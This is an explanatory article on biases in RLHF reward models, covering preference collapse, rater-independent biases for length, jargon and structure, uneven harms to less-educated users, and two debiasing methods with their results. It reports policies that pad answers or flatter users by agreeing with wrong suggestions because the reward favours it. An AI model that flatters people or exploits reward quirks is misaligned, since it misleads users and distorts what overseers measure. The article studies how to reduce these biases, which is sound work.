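Strong optimisation can erase minority preferences even when the reward is accurate, a problem that *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls "preference collapse". With no penalty for moving away from the base model, a policy that maximises reward always gives the majority's answer, whether the majority is 51 or 99 per cent. The paper proposes a different penalty that makes the policy's answers match the shares implied by the reward, so a 59–41 split among raters would remain 59–41 in the output. It recommends this only for questions of opinion, because on factual questions such as arithmetic the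 policy would be wrong as often as its raters.

Matching these shares prevents exaggeration but doesn't correct the reward. If the 59–41 split came from a preference for padded answers, the policy would still pad its answers more often than not. If the reward model had learned a bonus for lists that no rater intended, the policy would reproduce that too.

### Who bears the cost?

These findings fit poorly with the view of critics who expect a reward's biases to serve whoever holds power. No social group obviously benefits when a chatbot uses too many bullet points. Companies that charge by the amount of text might profit from long answers, but that wouldn't explain why several newer reward models penalise length.

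A bias that benefits nobody can still harm some people more than others. Confident wrong answers are most dangerous to people who can't check them, such as those who can't afford a lawyer. Jargon is a small nuisance to a specialist but may make an answer useless to someone reading in a second language. If a reward penalises the names of minority groups, a policy trained on it might avoid discussing those groups, even when a member of one asks for help. These harms are plausible, but none of the studies measured them.

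In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward model was much worse at predicting new choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from other participants in their command of English or the topics they discussed. But nearly all of them joined in a second round of recruitment, designed to include more people with less schooling, so something about that round, rather than education, may explain the result. If education is the cause, the reward model serves these users worse even though no rater or developer wanted it to.

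Critics can still ask who decides which biases to look for. Developers corrected the preference for length, which is easy to notice and measure, but it took outside researchers to show that they had overcorrected. A bias that mostly affects people with little influence over developers might go unnoticed for longer, so power could affect how long a bias lasts even if it didn't cause the bias.

### What happens when developers try to remove these biases?

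Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove each bias by training the reward models on 500 to 1,000 extra examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice. For jargon, an example might pair a plain answer that had won with a jargon-filled version of the one that had lost.

Average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. But the gains were concentrated in two features.

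| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The last three changes could be due to chance. The repair also made the reward models choose structured answers about 10 percentage points less often, although their original rate had matched people's. A developer who treats every departure from neutrality as a fault may therefore remove preferences people actually have.

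Fein and colleagues left the training alone and edited the finished reward model. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The team averaged these lists for wordy answers and for concise ones, took the difference between the averages, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes whatever part of h lies along that direction. The reward model can no longer use that part in its score, but it also loses anything useful stored there.

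Correcting the reward models reduced their biases about length and hedging, and the length correction also carried over to new prompts. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. On a broader test, the length correction lowered accuracy from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

The results varied more when the team tried to make the models reward confidence only in correct answers. In one model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the same edit lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength version left it at about 0.35.

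The method failed on flattery. Fein and colleagues couldn't make the reward models reward agreement with users' wrong suggestions less without side effects, such as rewarding agreement with correct ones less too. They conclude that the models represent agreement with the user along much the same direction as useful signals about quality, so a simple edit can't remove one without the other.
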